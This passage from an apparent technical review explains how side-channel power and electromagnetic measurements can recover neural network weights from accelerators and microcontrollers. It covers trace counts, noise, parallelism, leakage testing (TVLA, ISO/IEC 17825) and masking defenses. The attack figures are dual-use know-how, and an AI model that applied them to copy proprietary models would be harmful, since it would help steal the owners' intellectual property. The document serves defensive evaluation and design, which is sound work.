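Correlation analysis tells candidate weights apart by how the chip responds to different data. But a network that classifies images gradually discards the differences between pictures of the same class, so the data in its deeper layers vary less. ReLU also sets many values to zero. If the input to a weight is always zero, the weight never changes the total and no measurement can reveal it. Getting that weight wrong doesn't affect the network's output either, which is why the VGG-11 copy worked even though many weights in one late layer were wrong.

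This makes networks with random weights poor substitutes for trained ones. When the team gave the eight-layer network random weights, as the *BarraCUDA* experiments on Jetson boards had done, every estimate was wrong from the fourth or fifth layer onwards. The values either grew too large for the number format or shrank towards zero, which left almost no variety. Recovery reached much deeper layers in the trained network. A manufacturer that tests its chip with random weights could therefore underestimate how much of a real model can be recovered.

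Ordinary images also led to fewer errors than random inputs in nearly every layer, so restricting a camera to real scenes would not have stopped this simulated attack.

Errors can also spread from layer to layer, as well as within a sum, because the attacker calculates each layer's inputs from the estimates for the layers before it. In their 2024 survey, Horváth and colleagues considered this a fundamental obstacle. They added random errors to the weights of trained networks and measured the loss of accuracy. MobileNet, a compact network for phones, stayed above 77.8% accuracy only if the altered weights had a correlation of at least 0.9994 with the originals. They estimated that the best attacks at the time could reach 0.9975. The effect depended on architecture as well as depth, since DenseNet-121, with 121 layers, tolerated larger errors than MobileNet, with 27.

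Qaiss and colleagues found that many errors disappear during the computation. They changed one weight by the smallest possible step and compared the later running totals with the originals. Within a few additions, more than 80% of the totals were the same as before, because rounding had removed the difference. ReLU also removes errors when the wrong value and the right one are both negative, since it turns both into zero.

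The two results probably differ because Horváth and colleagues added random noise to the weights, whereas many of the errors in the simulated attack replaced a value with a neighbouring one, which hardly affects the network. Qaiss and colleagues didn't test MobileNet, so some compact networks may still be fragile, but a company shouldn't rely on an attacker's mistakes to make the copy useless.

### What an imperfect copy is worth

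The copy made from 5,000 traces was also as useful as an exact replica for making adversarial examples. When the team recovered only some layers and trained the rest, they needed much less training data to come within 1.1 percentage points of the original's accuracy. Adversarial examples made with these partial copies also worked better on the original than those made with a network trained from scratch. Losing even the first few layers can therefore harm a company.

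Adnan Siraj Rakin, a computer scientist at Binghamton University, made a similar distinction for large models in April 2026 on the ACM SIGARCH blog, Computer Architecture Today. Rakin considers it practically impossible to copy a large network exactly using existing side channels, and writes that none of them can reliably recover billions of weights. But an attacker may only need a functional copy, and Rakin thinks coarse information, such as how many weights are zero, could help them train one. This is Rakin's opinion rather than a measurement, but it agrees with the simulation.

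The trace counts above may understate the risk for networks that use simpler numbers. In binary networks each weight has only two possible values, and Horváth and colleagues cite attacks that recovered 99.99% or 100% of them. Qaiss and colleagues didn't test integer networks but say these may be easier to attack. One reason is that a 32-bit register normally has room for the exact sum of 8-bit products, so rounding doesn't hide the differences between weights. The STM32N6's accelerator works with 8-bit integers, so a manufacturer that uses it can't assume the floating-point results apply.

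### Adding realistic noise

The team simulated noise by adding random errors to the bit-flip counts. With a typical error of 4 bit flips, recovering a functional copy of the eight-layer network took about 200,000 traces instead of 5,000. With an error of 8, it took about 400,000, and with an error of 16, even 800,000 weren't enough.

Standard estimates for ciphers would give a much lower number. If all 16 bits of a register behave randomly, the number of flips varies by about 2 from one input to the next. With noise of 16 bit flips, the formula by Brier and colleagues gives

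$$\rho = \frac{2}{\sqrt{2^2 + 16^2}} \approx 0.12$$

and the rule of thumb for attacks on AES, $28/\rho^2$, then gives about 1,800 traces. This is less than a four-hundredth of the number that failed in the simulation. The rule assumes that wrong guesses look quite different from the right one, which isn't true of neighbouring weights. A company that used it to estimate the risk to a whole model would greatly overestimate how easy recovery is.

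Real noise can be far higher. Qaiss and colleagues adjusted their simulation until it matched the *BarraCUDA* results, which required noise of about 850 bit flips. They then simulated an attack on a trained version of the same network, EfficientNet-B0, with 12.24 million traces. The attack recovered only 33.9% of the first layer's weights exactly, and 1.74% of the second layer's. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports that the *BarraCUDA* team recorded around 15 million traces in ten days. At that rate, recording 12.24 million would take about eight days.

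In the simulation that reproduced *BarraCUDA*, the attack recovered 85.76% of the first layer and 76.39% of the second. But that network had random weights, and the attacker received the correct earlier values at every step, so mistakes couldn't accumulate. Several conditions differed between the two simulations, so it is hard to say which mattered most. Still, the comparison shows that recovering individual weights, with correct values supplied for the others, is a poor guide to whether a complete attack would succeed.

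Qaiss and colleagues call the exact recovery of a full model under realistic conditions an open challenge. They expect that cleaner measurements and more traces won't be enough without new techniques. This is reassuring for companies that run deep networks on GPUs, but the noise estimate comes from one laboratory's measurements of one kind of board, and simpler chips can be much less noisy.

### Parallel units that share an input

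Parallel arithmetic can also make weights harder to recover. *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (Brosch, Probst and colleagues, 2026) examines a common arrangement in which every multiplication unit receives the same input at the same time and multiplies it by a different weight. The attacker in this study can measure only the chip's total power draw or overall emissions.

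In a simulation without measurement noise, correlation analysis stopped working once about 15 units ran in parallel, because wrong guesses then matched the total better than the right one. When the attack targeted the first multiplication in each sum, it failed at about ten units.

This limit exists because the units share an input. If they worked on unrelated data, their currents would vary independently and an attacker could average out the other units by recording more traces. With a shared input, the currents tend to rise and fall together, so averaging doesn't separate them. The correlation for the right guess doesn't disappear, however. For the eighth running total in a sum, the team fitted it with

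$$\rho(n) \approx 0.482\,e^{-0.507n} + 0.393$$

where $n$ is the number of parallel units. This gives about 0.46 for four units and levels off at 0.39. (The formula fits poorly for a single unit, where it gives 0.68 although the simulated correlation is 1.) A correlation of 0.39 would normally be plenty for an attack. What protects the weights is that some wrong guesses have an even higher correlation.

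The team also built the circuit on an FPGA, using 8-bit weights. With one unit, about 20,000 traces were enough to identify the first two weights together. With eight units, the correct weights did not rank first even with 100,000 traces. The attack therefore reached its limit sooner on the real circuit than in the noise-free simulation.

Fifteen units is low by the standards of modern accelerators, but the bound applies to the number of units that contribute to a measurement, not to the number on the chip. Brosch and colleagues excluded localised electromagnetic measurements, which can pick up mainly one part of a chip. An attacker who can open the device may be able to make such a measurement, so the bound is no substitute for other protection in a product that customers can take apart. It is more useful where an attacker can observe only the total power draw.

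How well parallelism protects the weights also depends on how data moves through the accelerator. In the small arrays that Yoshida and colleagues attacked, the units processed different inputs, so more traces could reduce the noise from the other units. In the *Kraken* attack on GPUs, threads that shared a weight made the signal stronger. A designer therefore needs to know how many units share an input, and how many share a weight, before counting parallelism as a defence.

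Brosch and colleagues report that the attack on AMD-Xilinx's DPU accelerator recovered weights from the first two layers, and only from filters with one input channel and one output channel. Even two channels made recovery harder because the accelerator processes channels in parallel. The attack therefore doesn't show that anyone can recover a typical network from this accelerator.

### One exact weight from a microcontroller

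Attacks on microcontrollers have become more precise since the 2019 study by Batina and colleagues, which recovered seven bits of each 32-bit weight. *Guess My Weight* (Fillo, Mikulec and colleagues, October 2026) reported using a profiled attack to recover all 32 bits of a weight on an Arm Cortex-M4, a common microcontroller processor.

The team first recorded 50,000 traces with known weights, and then needed few traces from the network under attack. In repeated trials, 73 traces gave the exact weight 88% of the time, 171 gave it 99% of the time, and 263 or more gave it every time. Limiting the number of inferences on a customer's device would therefore be a weak defence against this kind of attack, since the attacker can take most of the measurements beforehand on a device they control.

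The experiment covered only the first weight of the first layer in a very small network. The attacker could choose the input to that weight and knew that the weight lay between −2 and 2. The team also prepared and carried out the attack on the same board, whereas a thief would usually have to prepare on a different one. Fillo and colleagues leave other devices and deeper layers to future work. The first weight in a sum is also easier to recover, because its product is not rounded into an earlier total. It would therefore be wrong to estimate the traces needed for a whole network by multiplying 171 by its number of weights, or to assume that 171 traces would reveal them all.

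The noise level may be a more useful result for manufacturers. Fillo and colleagues report a point where the noise in one trace was two to three times the effect of a single bit, compared with an estimated 850 times for the Jetson board. In the simulation by Qaiss and colleagues, noise of 4 bit flips still allowed a functional copy of an eight-layer network. The two cases differ in number format, among other things, so this doesn't prove that someone could copy such a network from a microcontroller. But the failure at realistic GPU noise doesn't mean a small network on a microcontroller is safe.

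### When only a small part of the model is secret

When a company adapts a public model with LoRA, the original weights stay fixed, as *LoRA as Oracle* (2026) explains, and only the added ones are secret. For a matrix of original weights $W$, the adapted layer uses

$$W' = W + BA$$

where $B$ and $A$ are two narrow matrices. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 8 columns and $A$ has 8 rows, they contain 65,536 weights together, or about 0.4% as many. The company's own work is in those 65,536 numbers.

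Horvath and colleagues say that recovering a full model remains difficult largely because of the computing power needed for each weight. Recovery takes less computing power when fewer weights are secret, so a company should base its estimate on the number of secret weights rather than the size of the whole model.

But recovering fewer secret weights doesn't necessarily take fewer traces. In the simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, the number of traces depended mainly on the model's depth, and a company may add LoRA weights to many layers of a deep model. None of these studies recovered a set of LoRA weights from a chip, so the argument is a reason for caution, not evidence that such models are already exposed.

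Some protection schemes for adapted models don't address this risk. *LoREnc* (2026) proposes encrypting part of a public model's weights together with the LoRA weights, so that only authorised users can run the adapted model on their devices. It aims to stop people from reconstructing the model from the stored files, and explicitly excludes physical side channels. A company that uses such a scheme still has to protect the adapted weights while the chip computes with them.

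## Testing a design for leakage

A manufacturer that adds protection to a chip has to find out whether it works. It could hire a team to attack the chip, but the attack might fail only because the team picked the wrong method or ran out of time. A leakage test is more general because it checks whether the traces depend on the data at all, without trying to recover the data.

The usual test is Test Vector Leakage Assessment, or TVLA. *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* (Goodwill, Jun and colleagues, 2011) proposed it for chips that run AES. According to *Beyond TVLA* (Mikulec, Breier and Hou, 2026), it is still the only established leakage test that researchers apply to neural networks.

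### Comparing two sets of traces

The evaluator records one set of traces while the chip processes the same input repeatedly, and a second set while it processes random inputs. The secret, whether a key or a set of weights, stays the same throughout. The evaluator alternates between the two kinds of input because the chip could slowly warm up during the recording and create a difference between the sets that is unrelated to the data.

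If the chip doesn't leak, the two sets should look alike at every moment. To check this, the evaluator lines up the traces and computes Welch's t at each time point:

$$t = \frac{\mu_1 - \mu_2}{\sqrt{\dfrac{\sigma_1^2}{N_1} + \dfrac{\sigma_2^2}{N_2}}}$$

Here $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average readings in the two sets, $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are their standard deviations, and $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of traces. The denominator is how much the difference in averages would typically vary by chance. By convention, a t above 4.5 or below −4.5 counts as leakage. Chance alone produces such a value about 7 times in a million.

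Goodwill and colleagues tried the method on three AES devices. An unprotected smart card reached a t of 74.9, and four minutes of recording were enough to fail it. An unprotected circuit on an FPGA reached 190. A masked circuit on the same type of board stayed below 4 in a test with three hours of recording. The masked device couldn't repeat an operation with the same key and data, so the team had to skip the comparison of fixed and random inputs. They instead used t-tests that sort the traces by the value of a bit or byte inside the cipher. A report that a device "passed TVLA" should therefore specify which comparisons the evaluator made.

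### How the number of traces decides the result

Suppose a leak shifts the average reading by 0.02, and the standard deviation is 1 in both sets. With 10,000 traces per set, the expected result is

$$t = \frac{0.02}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{10{,}000} + \frac{1}{10{,}000}}} \approx 1.4$$

and the chip passes. With 200,000 traces per set, t is about 6.3 and the same chip fails. The measured t also varies by about 1 from one test to the next, so each number of traces gives only a certain chance of detecting the leak:

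| Traces per set | Expected t | Chance of exceeding 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.4 | 0.1% |
| 50,000 | 3.2 | 9% |
| 100,000 | 4.5 | 49% |
| 200,000 | 6.3 | 97% |

A pass therefore means little unless the evaluator also gives the number of traces. The result also depends on the quality of the measurement. Doubling the noise halves t, and compensating for that takes four times as many traces, so a chip that passes in a poorly equipped laboratory can fail in a good one.

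In *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825*, Whitnall and Oswald looked at how small a leak can be and still help an attacker. They successfully attacked AES on two microcontrollers and an RFID chip at points where the averages differed by as little as 0.04 to 0.06 standard deviations. Other researchers have broken masked circuits with up to 500 million traces, so Whitnall and Oswald argue that differences of 0.001 standard deviations matter too. Reliably detecting a difference that small would take nearly 52 million traces, even with a threshold much lower than 4.5.

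To judge a protection, an evaluator should test the chip with and without it, using the same equipment. If the unprotected version fails after 1,000 traces per set and the protected one still passes with a million, the protection has reduced the difference in averages, relative to the noise, by a factor of roughly 30 or more.

Many protections depend on random numbers, so the evaluator can run a stricter control by switching off the random number generator, leaving the rest of the circuit as it is, and repeating the test. The chip should now fail. If it passes, the measurement isn't sensitive enough to detect a leak that is almost certainly there, and a pass with the generator on is no evidence that the protection works.

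### False alarms in long traces

A false-alarm chance of 7 in a million per time point gives about 0.7 false alarms on average in a trace of 100,000 points. If the points are independent, roughly half of all leak-free chips would show at least one. *Rosita++* (2021), which presents a tool for removing leakage from cipher software, warns that a threshold of 4.5 is inadequate for large numbers of points. The problem is worse for neural networks because their traces are long. In the experiment by Mikulec and colleagues, 108,300 time points covered just one unit of a small network on a microcontroller.

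Goodwill and colleagues dealt with this by running the test twice on separate traces. A device fails only if t crosses the threshold at the same moment and in the same direction both times. With 100,000 independent points, this happens by chance about twice in a million tests.

The alternative is to raise the threshold. To keep the overall risk of a false alarm at 5%, the evaluator divides 5% by the number of points. For 100,000 points, this raises the threshold from 4.5 to about 5.0. Whitnall and Oswald prefer this approach because all the traces go into one test instead of two smaller ones. One leak-free chip in 20 will still fail, and a manufacturer that finds this too many can choose a lower risk and record more traces.

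### Testing for weights instead of inputs

Comparing fixed and random inputs shows whether the traces depend on the inputs, but a company protecting its weights needs to know whether the traces reveal the weights. An accelerator copies each input into a register before multiplying it by a weight, and this copying alone can push t above 4.5, even though it involves no weights.

The test can also miss a leak if the fixed input is an unlucky choice. A random 8-bit value contains four ones on average. If the fixed input produces a value with four ones, such as 15 (00001111), the average number of ones is the same in both sets and t stays near zero, even if the register leaks strongly. An evaluator should therefore try several fixed inputs.

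A more direct test keeps the inputs the same and changes the secret. *SPARC* (2026), a method for checking processor designs in simulation, does this for cryptographic keys. It runs the simulated processor with two different keys, counts ones and bit flips in each clock cycle, and computes t from the counts. Because only the key differs, any real difference in the counts must come from the key. The designer can then trace the difference to particular signals and fix them before paying for manufacture. Counting bit flips misses some physical effects, such as interference between neighbouring wires, so the finished chip still needs testing.

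A manufacturer can do the same with two sets of weights, but memory encryption complicates the comparison. The two sets have different ciphertexts, so the chip's activity while loading them also differs. The test would then show a leak even if the decrypted weights were perfectly protected. That leak would be harmless, since anyone who can read the external memory already has the ciphertext. The evaluator can avoid this problem by re-encrypting the weights many times during the test, with a new key or version number each time. The ciphertext then varies randomly for both sets, and only the decrypted weights differ consistently between them.

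### What a pass or a fail leaves open

Failing a leakage test doesn't prove that anyone can recover the weights. *Rosita* (2019), the predecessor of *Rosita++*, cautions that detecting leakage gives little information about how exploitable it is. This applies especially to neural networks. In simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, even noise-free leakage wasn't enough to copy ResNet-18.

Testers also can't infer how many traces an attack would need from the number needed to detect a leak. Whitnall and Oswald stress that an attack can take fewer, because the attacker looks for one particular dependence while the test has to look for any. Passing a test with 200,000 traces therefore doesn't establish that a chip is safe for 200,000 inferences.

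Welch's t compares only averages, so a design can also pass while leaking in ways that don't change the average. For example, a masked chip might split a secret bit into two random bits that give the secret when XORed, and process both at once. If the secret is 0, the two bits are 00 or 11, so the chip handles either zero or two ones. If the secret is 1, they are 01 or 10, so it always handles exactly one. The average number of ones is the same in both cases, so t stays near zero. But the current varies from trace to trace with the number of ones when the secret is 0, and only from noise when it is 1.

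A second-order test can detect this. The evaluator squares each reading's distance from the average before computing t, so the test compares how widely the readings vary. If the chip handles the two bits at different times, the evaluator multiplies readings from two time points instead. This takes much more computation, because a trace with 100,000 points has about 5 billion pairs. At a threshold of 4.5, chance alone would produce about 34,000 false alarms, so the evaluator has to raise the threshold or have a good reason to test only some of the pairs.

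Another option is the Anderson–Darling test, which compares the whole distribution of readings. Mikulec and colleagues used it on a network that performs its multiplications in random order. In one comparison with 25,000 traces per set, t stayed below 4.5 at every time point, while the Anderson–Darling test crossed an equally strict threshold at three of the 108,300 points. This is weak evidence by itself, since chance would produce 0.7 such crossings on average. But the team also used points selected with this test to recover the exponent of one weight, which gives its size to within a factor of two. This was a modest success, because they had assumed that the weight lay between −0.5 and 0.5, which left only 14 possible exponents, but it shows why comparing averages is not enough to test a protected network.

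Whitnall and Oswald borrow the idea of coverage from software testing, where it means the share of a program that the tests have run. An evaluation of AES can try only a tiny fraction of the possible keys and inputs, and a network has far more possible weights. A pass on the first layer doesn't carry over to a later layer with a different size or number format, or to one that runs in software on another processor. A pass based on power measurements doesn't carry over to electromagnetic emissions, and a pass based on measuring the whole chip doesn't carry over to a measurement that picks up mainly one part. The test should also use weights from a trained network, not random ones.

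### What the standards cover

ISO/IEC 17825 is an international standard for testing cryptographic modules, devices or circuits that perform encryption and hold keys. Its first edition, from 2016, used TVLA as the only required test for statistical attacks on ciphers like AES. It specified 10,000 traces for security level 3 and 100,000 for level 4, the highest. It allowed a false-alarm rate of 5% at each time point, compared with about 0.001% in the original TVLA method. Whitnall and Oswald calculated that even with the test run twice, a leak-free device would fail more than half the time once its traces had 600 independent points. They also found that the 10,000 traces specified for level 3 were too few to reliably detect the small leaks they had measured on real chips.

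The second edition of ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024) revises the test methods, which cover first-order attacks and offer "low to medium" assurance. They can't offer more because the tester treats the device as a closed box and doesn't adapt the test to its design or countermeasures. According to the standard, attackers with more resources may succeed against a device that passed. The standard also excludes leakage outside the cryptographic operations, such as emissions while a key travels over an internal bus.

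FIPS 140-3 is the main standard for cryptographic modules in the United States and Canada, but a certificate doesn't necessarily mean that a module was tested for leakage. Markku-Juhani Saarinen of the security company PQShield expected levels 3 and 4 of the standard to use the tests in ISO/IEC 17825. The US standards agency NIST has its own document on approved tests, Schaffer's *CMVP Approved Non-Invasive Attack Mitigation Test Metrics* (2020), which replaces an annex of ISO/IEC 19790, an international standard that sets security requirements for cryptographic modules. Schaffer's 2021 draft revision was still in development in January 2025, and NIST's *FIPS 140-3 IG and RFG Announcements* list no new guidance on these tests in 2025 or 2026.

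Common Criteria is an international scheme that, together with the payment industry's EMVCo, dominates the smart card market. Its evaluators instead try the most effective known attacks, which a group of experts called JHAS selects. This can provide stronger evidence than a fixed test because evaluators can adapt an attack to the chip. But the work grows as new attacks appear, and Whitnall and Oswald point out that JHAS doesn't publish its list. Outsiders therefore can't check whether it includes any attacks on neural networks.

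None of these public standards sets a test for weights. ISO/IEC 17825 lists keys, passwords, PINs and biometric data as examples of the secrets it protects. A Common Criteria evaluation checks the manufacturer's own security claims, so a manufacturer could in principle name the weights as something the chip protects and have evaluators attack the multipliers. Without such a claim, a certificate may cover the decryption engine, but it is not evidence that the arithmetic after decryption is protected against leakage.

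### What a credible claim must state

Until a standard for weights exists, buyers have to judge manufacturers' and researchers' claims one by one. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *No TPU Left Behind*, for instance, report that their protection for Google's Edge TPU brought t below 4.5 for most of a network. A company considering it would want to know which layers were the exceptions. A credible claim should state:

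- Which adversary the test represents, including whether they can open the device, choose its inputs, or practise on an identical one.
- Whether the evaluator measured power or electromagnetic emissions, and whether the measurement took in the whole chip or mainly one part.
- What differed between the two sets of traces. If only the inputs did, the result is less direct evidence about the weights.
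- The order of the test. A design that claims to withstand second-order attacks needs a second-order test.
- The number of traces per set, the number of time points and the threshold. With these, a reader can work out the smallest leak that the test would probably have found. For a million traces per set and a threshold of 4.5, it is a difference of about 0.009 standard deviations, which the test would detect 95% of the time.
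- Which layers the test covered, whether the weights came from a trained network, and whether any layers ran in software.
- Whether the evaluator switched off the source of randomness as a control, and how many traces it then took for the chip to fail.
- Whether the tested chip had the same settings as the product on sale, with every protection active.

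## Masking the computation

A chip can avoid leaking a weight by never holding the whole weight in one place. Masking does this by splitting each secret into random parts, called shares, and computing on each share separately. Researchers have refined masking for AES for more than 20 years. They began building masked hardware for neural networks in 2020, so far mostly for small networks.

### A weight of 11 in two shares

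Suppose again that an accelerator multiplies a weight of 11 by an input of 5. It works modulo 256, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 256, as an 8-bit register does when a number is too big to fit.

1. A random number generator picks a number from 0 to 255, say 200. This is one share.
2. The chip subtracts 200 from 11. The result is −189, or 67 modulo 256. This is the other share.
3. The chip multiplies each share by 5. This gives 1,000 and 335, or 232 and 79 modulo 256.
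4. At the end, the chip adds the results. 232 plus 79 is 311, or 55 modulo 256, which is 11 × 5.

For any weight $w$ with shares $w_1$ and $w_2$, and any input $x$,

$$w_1 x + w_2 x \equiv (w_1 + w_2)\,x \equiv w x \pmod{256}$$

In the next inference, the generator might pick 31. The other share is then 236, the products are 155 and 156, and the sum is again 55. Each share on its own is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 255, whatever the weight is, so an attacker who measures the chip while it computes 232 learns nothing about the weight of 11. Correlation analysis on a single value fails because the attacker must predict what the chip computes for each possible weight, and that value changes randomly from one inference to the next.

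The chip has to generate new shares for every inference. If it kept using 200 and 67, an attacker could recover each share like an ordinary weight and add the two to get the real one. The chip also can't combine the results after each multiplication, because the combined result, 55, depends on the weight. It has to carry both parts through the rest of the network and combine them only at the final answer.

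Step 2 also has a weakness, because the chip needs the whole weight to compute the second share. A decryption engine that delivered the weight already split would be safer.

### Cheap and expensive operations

Sums are easy to mask. To add two secret values, the chip adds their first shares together and their second shares together, so the two shares of one value never mix. Multiplying by a public number is just as easy. Masking doubles the work, but the circuits are still ordinary adders and multipliers.

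Multiplying two secrets is harder, and a network has to do it from its second layer on. The inputs to that layer depend on the first layer's weights, so they have to stay in shares as well. The product then has four parts:

$$(w_1 + w_2)(x_1 + x_2) = w_1 x_1 + w_1 x_2 + w_2 x_1 + w_2 x_2$$

If the weight of 11 is split into 200 and 67, and the input of 5 into 30 and 231, the four parts are 112, 120, 218 and 117 modulo 256. They add up to 567, which is 55 modulo 256. The order of the additions matters, because adding 112 and 218 first gives 74, which is 11 × 30 modulo 256 and therefore depends on the whole weight. If the weight were 0, this partial sum would be 0 whatever the random numbers were. To prevent this, the chip adds a fresh random number to some of the parts before combining them and removes it elsewhere. The number of parts grows to nine with three shares per value and 16 with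 four.

Activation functions and comparisons take a lot of computation for a related reason. ReLU depends on whether a total is negative, which cannot be determined from either share alone. The sign depends on the carries from adding the shares, but the chip must not add them directly. It must compute each carry in masked form, bit by bit, and every carry involves a product of secrets. Finding the largest of the network's output scores requires the same kind of circuit.

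### Boolean and arithmetic shares

The shares in the example are arithmetic shares, which add up to the secret. Boolean shares give the secret when XORed. For example, 11 (1011) could be split into 0110 and 1101. Boolean shares suit operations on single bits. To invert a secret bit, the chip inverts just one of its shares, and the sign of a number is its top bit.

A design can easily combine Boolean shares by accident. If the chip overwrites the share 0110 with the share 1101 in the same register, three bits flip, one for each 1 in the weight 1011. The current then depends on the weight, although the register never held it.

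Addition takes much more logic and randomness with Boolean shares than with arithmetic shares, because of the carries. *ModuloNET* (Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022), which describes a masked accelerator for FPGAs, gives estimates for a 15-bit adder. Boolean shares require about 716 lookup tables, the small blocks that make up an FPGA's logic, and 45 random bits per clock cycle. Arithmetic shares require only one additional adder of 5 to 10 lookup tables, and 15 random bits.

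Many designs therefore use arithmetic shares for the sums and Boolean shares for the activation function, and convert between them. XORing the Boolean shares and then subtracting a random number would produce correct arithmetic shares, but it would expose the whole secret between the two steps. Secure conversion circuits avoid this but need more logic and randomness. Hutter and Rezaei Shahmirzadi present circuits that withstand first- and second-order attacks in *Efficient Boolean-to-Arithmetic Mask Conversion in Hardware*, and note that earlier research mostly covered software. A network may have to convert at every layer, and Lee and colleagues warn that the overhead could become prohibitive in large models.

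### Glitches and threshold implementations

A masked design can be correct in theory and still leak in hardware. Signals reach a logic gate at slightly different times, so its output may change several times before it settles. These brief wrong values, called glitches, don't affect the result, but they use current.

Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu (2020), in *BoMaNet*, another masked accelerator, give an example. Their circuit computes the AND of two secret bits, $a$ and $b$, from the shares $a_0$, $a_1$, $b_0$ and $b_1$. It adds a random bit before it combines the products of the shares. If the random bit arrives late, a gate briefly outputs

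$$a_0 b_0 \oplus a_0 b_1 = a_0 (b_0 \oplus b_1) = a_0 b$$

Whenever $a_0$ is 1, the wire briefly carries the secret $b$. BoMaNet prevents this with registers that hold each signal until the others have arrived.

Threshold implementations don't depend on the order of arrival. They divide the computation so that every piece of the circuit lacks at least one share of each secret. Whatever glitches occur in a piece, it can't reconstruct a secret from shares it doesn't receive. For the AND of two bits with three shares each, the pieces are

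$$\begin{aligned} c_1 &= a_2b_2 \oplus a_2b_3 \oplus a_3b_2 \\ c_2 &= a_3b_3 \oplus a_3b_1 \oplus a_1b_3 \\ c_3 &= a_1b_1 \oplus a_1b_2 \oplus a_2b_1 \end{aligned}$$

The piece that computes $c_1$ never receives $a_1$ or $b_1$, and so on. XORing the three outputs gives $ab$.

This typically takes $td + 1$ shares, where $d$ is the order of attack the design should resist and $t$ is the largest number of secret bits the function multiplies together. An AND multiplies two bits, so first-order protection takes three shares. The shares must also stay random and independent of each other, which requires fresh random bits for some operations. ModuloNET uses domain-oriented masking, which needs only $d + 1$ shares but relies on registers and random bits to keep glitches from spreading.

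### MaskedNet and the sign bit

*MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented the first neural network hardware with masking against power analysis. The design runs on an FPGA and recognises handwritten digits with a binarised network, in which each weight is −1 or +1.

MaskedNet splits the inputs into random shares and leaves the weights whole. This also makes the running totals random, and it avoids multiplying two secrets. It works for binarised networks because multiplying a random number by −1 or +1 leaves it just as random. It wouldn't be enough for ordinary 8-bit weights, because the products would still depend on the weight. A weight of 0 would turn each share into 0, and a weight of 128 would turn each share into either 0 or 128.

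An attack succeeded after 200 traces with the random number generator switched off, but failed even with 100,000 traces when it was on. The improvement for the weights may be smaller than this difference, because a separate attack on the unprotected adders needed about 45,000 traces to identify four weights, and 100,000 is only about twice that many.

The adders also had a leak that AES doesn't have. Ciphers use modular arithmetic, but neural networks use ordinary subtraction, which can give a negative result, so the sign bit of the resulting share depends on the pixel. If MaskedNet subtracts a random number between 0 and 255 from a pixel value, the difference is negative 21% of the time for a pixel of 200 and 80% of the time for a pixel of 50.

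Dubey and colleagues used hiding to protect the sign bit. A circuit resets the bit and its opposite to 0, then computes both, so that roughly the same number of wires switch each time. After 40,000 traces, they could still tell a 0 from a 1.

The protected version needs 2.7 times as many lookup tables and takes 7,248 clock cycles per image instead of 3,192, about 2.3 times as many. (The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for the delay, which doesn't match the cycle counts.)

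### BoMaNet and ModuloNET

BoMaNet avoids the sign problem by using Boolean shares throughout, with a masked version of every operation. It also runs a binarised network on an FPGA, but a single adder does all the sums in turn.

The masked adder takes 100 cycles to finish an addition, so the accelerator works on 101 sums in rotation and starts a new addition every cycle. If it waited for each result before starting the next addition, the first layer would run about 100 times slower. The rotation keeps the added delay to 3.5%, but the accelerator has to store all the unfinished sums. The area grows 5.9 times, mostly because of this storage. The masked adder accounts for only about an eighth of the additional lookup tables.

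The test of BoMaNet used two million traces and found leakage only at the start, which Dubey and colleagues attribute to the chip loading its inputs, not to the weights. Recording the traces took a week, and calculating a single t-test took three days. The researchers estimate that recording 100 million traces, as others have done for AES, would take about a year. Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues later tried other adders in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-channel Attacks* (2022), and report that masking multiplies the product of area and delay by 4.7 to 5.4, depending on the adder.

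ModuloNET changes the network instead of the circuits. It does its arithmetic modulo a fixed number, so the shares have no sign to leak and the sums can use efficient arithmetic shares. The activation function and the final comparison use Boolean shares. The network needs adapted training and is slightly less accurate than an ordinary binarised network. It recognised 98.77% of handwritten digits, compared with 99.04% for the ordinary network, and 87.83% of a harder set of colour images, compared with 88.60%.

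For the leakage test, Dubey and colleagues slowed the clock to 1.5 MHz to get clean measurements. At that speed, an inference with the full network would have taken 1.9 seconds, so they reduced the hidden layers from 1,024 units to 64. This reduction is reasonable for a circuit that computes one unit at a time, but it wouldn't be for one that computes many in parallel. They found no first-order leakage with a million traces per set, or with ten million for a short part of the computation. In a control with the random number generator off, the same circuit leaked clearly.

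### A masked chip from MIT

At the ISSCC chip conference in 2022, Maji, Banerjee and colleagues at MIT presented an accelerator that uses threshold implementations. They tested it with two million traces. Applying the method directly to ordinary multiply-accumulate circuits would have increased energy use 37.9 times, according to Lee and colleagues, whose team includes two of the chip's designers.

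The designers reduced this by allowing only powers of two as weights, such as 1, 2 and 4. Multiplying by a power of two only shifts the bits, and the chip can shift each Boolean share separately. For example, 5 (0101) could be split into the shares 0011 and 0110. Shifting both by one place gives 0110 and 1100, which XOR to 1010, or 10. Intermediate shares in the accumulator can still become dependent on each other, so the designers avoided combining such shares where possible and otherwise added fresh random bits.

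The finished accelerator takes up 64% more area than an unprotected one and uses 5.5 times as much energy. Restricting the weights had little effect on accuracy in detecting irregular heartbeats and epileptic seizures. A manufacturer with a different kind of network would have to retrain it with the restricted weights and check that it is still accurate enough.

| Design | Hardware and weights | Traces in the test | Area compared with unprotected version | Time or energy compared with unprotected version |
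|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet | FPGA, binarised | 100,000 | 2.7 times the lookup tables | 2.3 times the cycles |
| BoMaNet | FPGA, binarised | 2 million | 5.9 times | 3.5% more time |
| ModuloNET | FPGA, binarised | 1 million per set | 3.1 times the lookup tables | Under 0.1% more cycles |
| MIT chip | Custom chip, powers of two | 2 million | 1.6 times | 5.5 times the energy |

The trace counts aren't directly comparable, because MaskedNet's comes from an attack and those for BoMaNet and ModuloNET come from leakage tests. The area figures also depend on how much of the design needs masking. ModuloNET's version for image recognition needs only 1.9 times as many lookup tables as its unprotected counterpart, because that network has more control logic that doesn't need masking.

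### Fixed-point numbers and software

A later FPGA design uses fixed-point numbers, which store fractions as scaled integers. These are much closer than binarised weights to what commercial accelerators use, and Lee and colleagues consider the design a step towards practical use. Its designers found no leakage in a t-test with two million measurements. They report that it runs up to 38 times as fast as masked software and has about 4.1 times the throughput of other masked accelerators.

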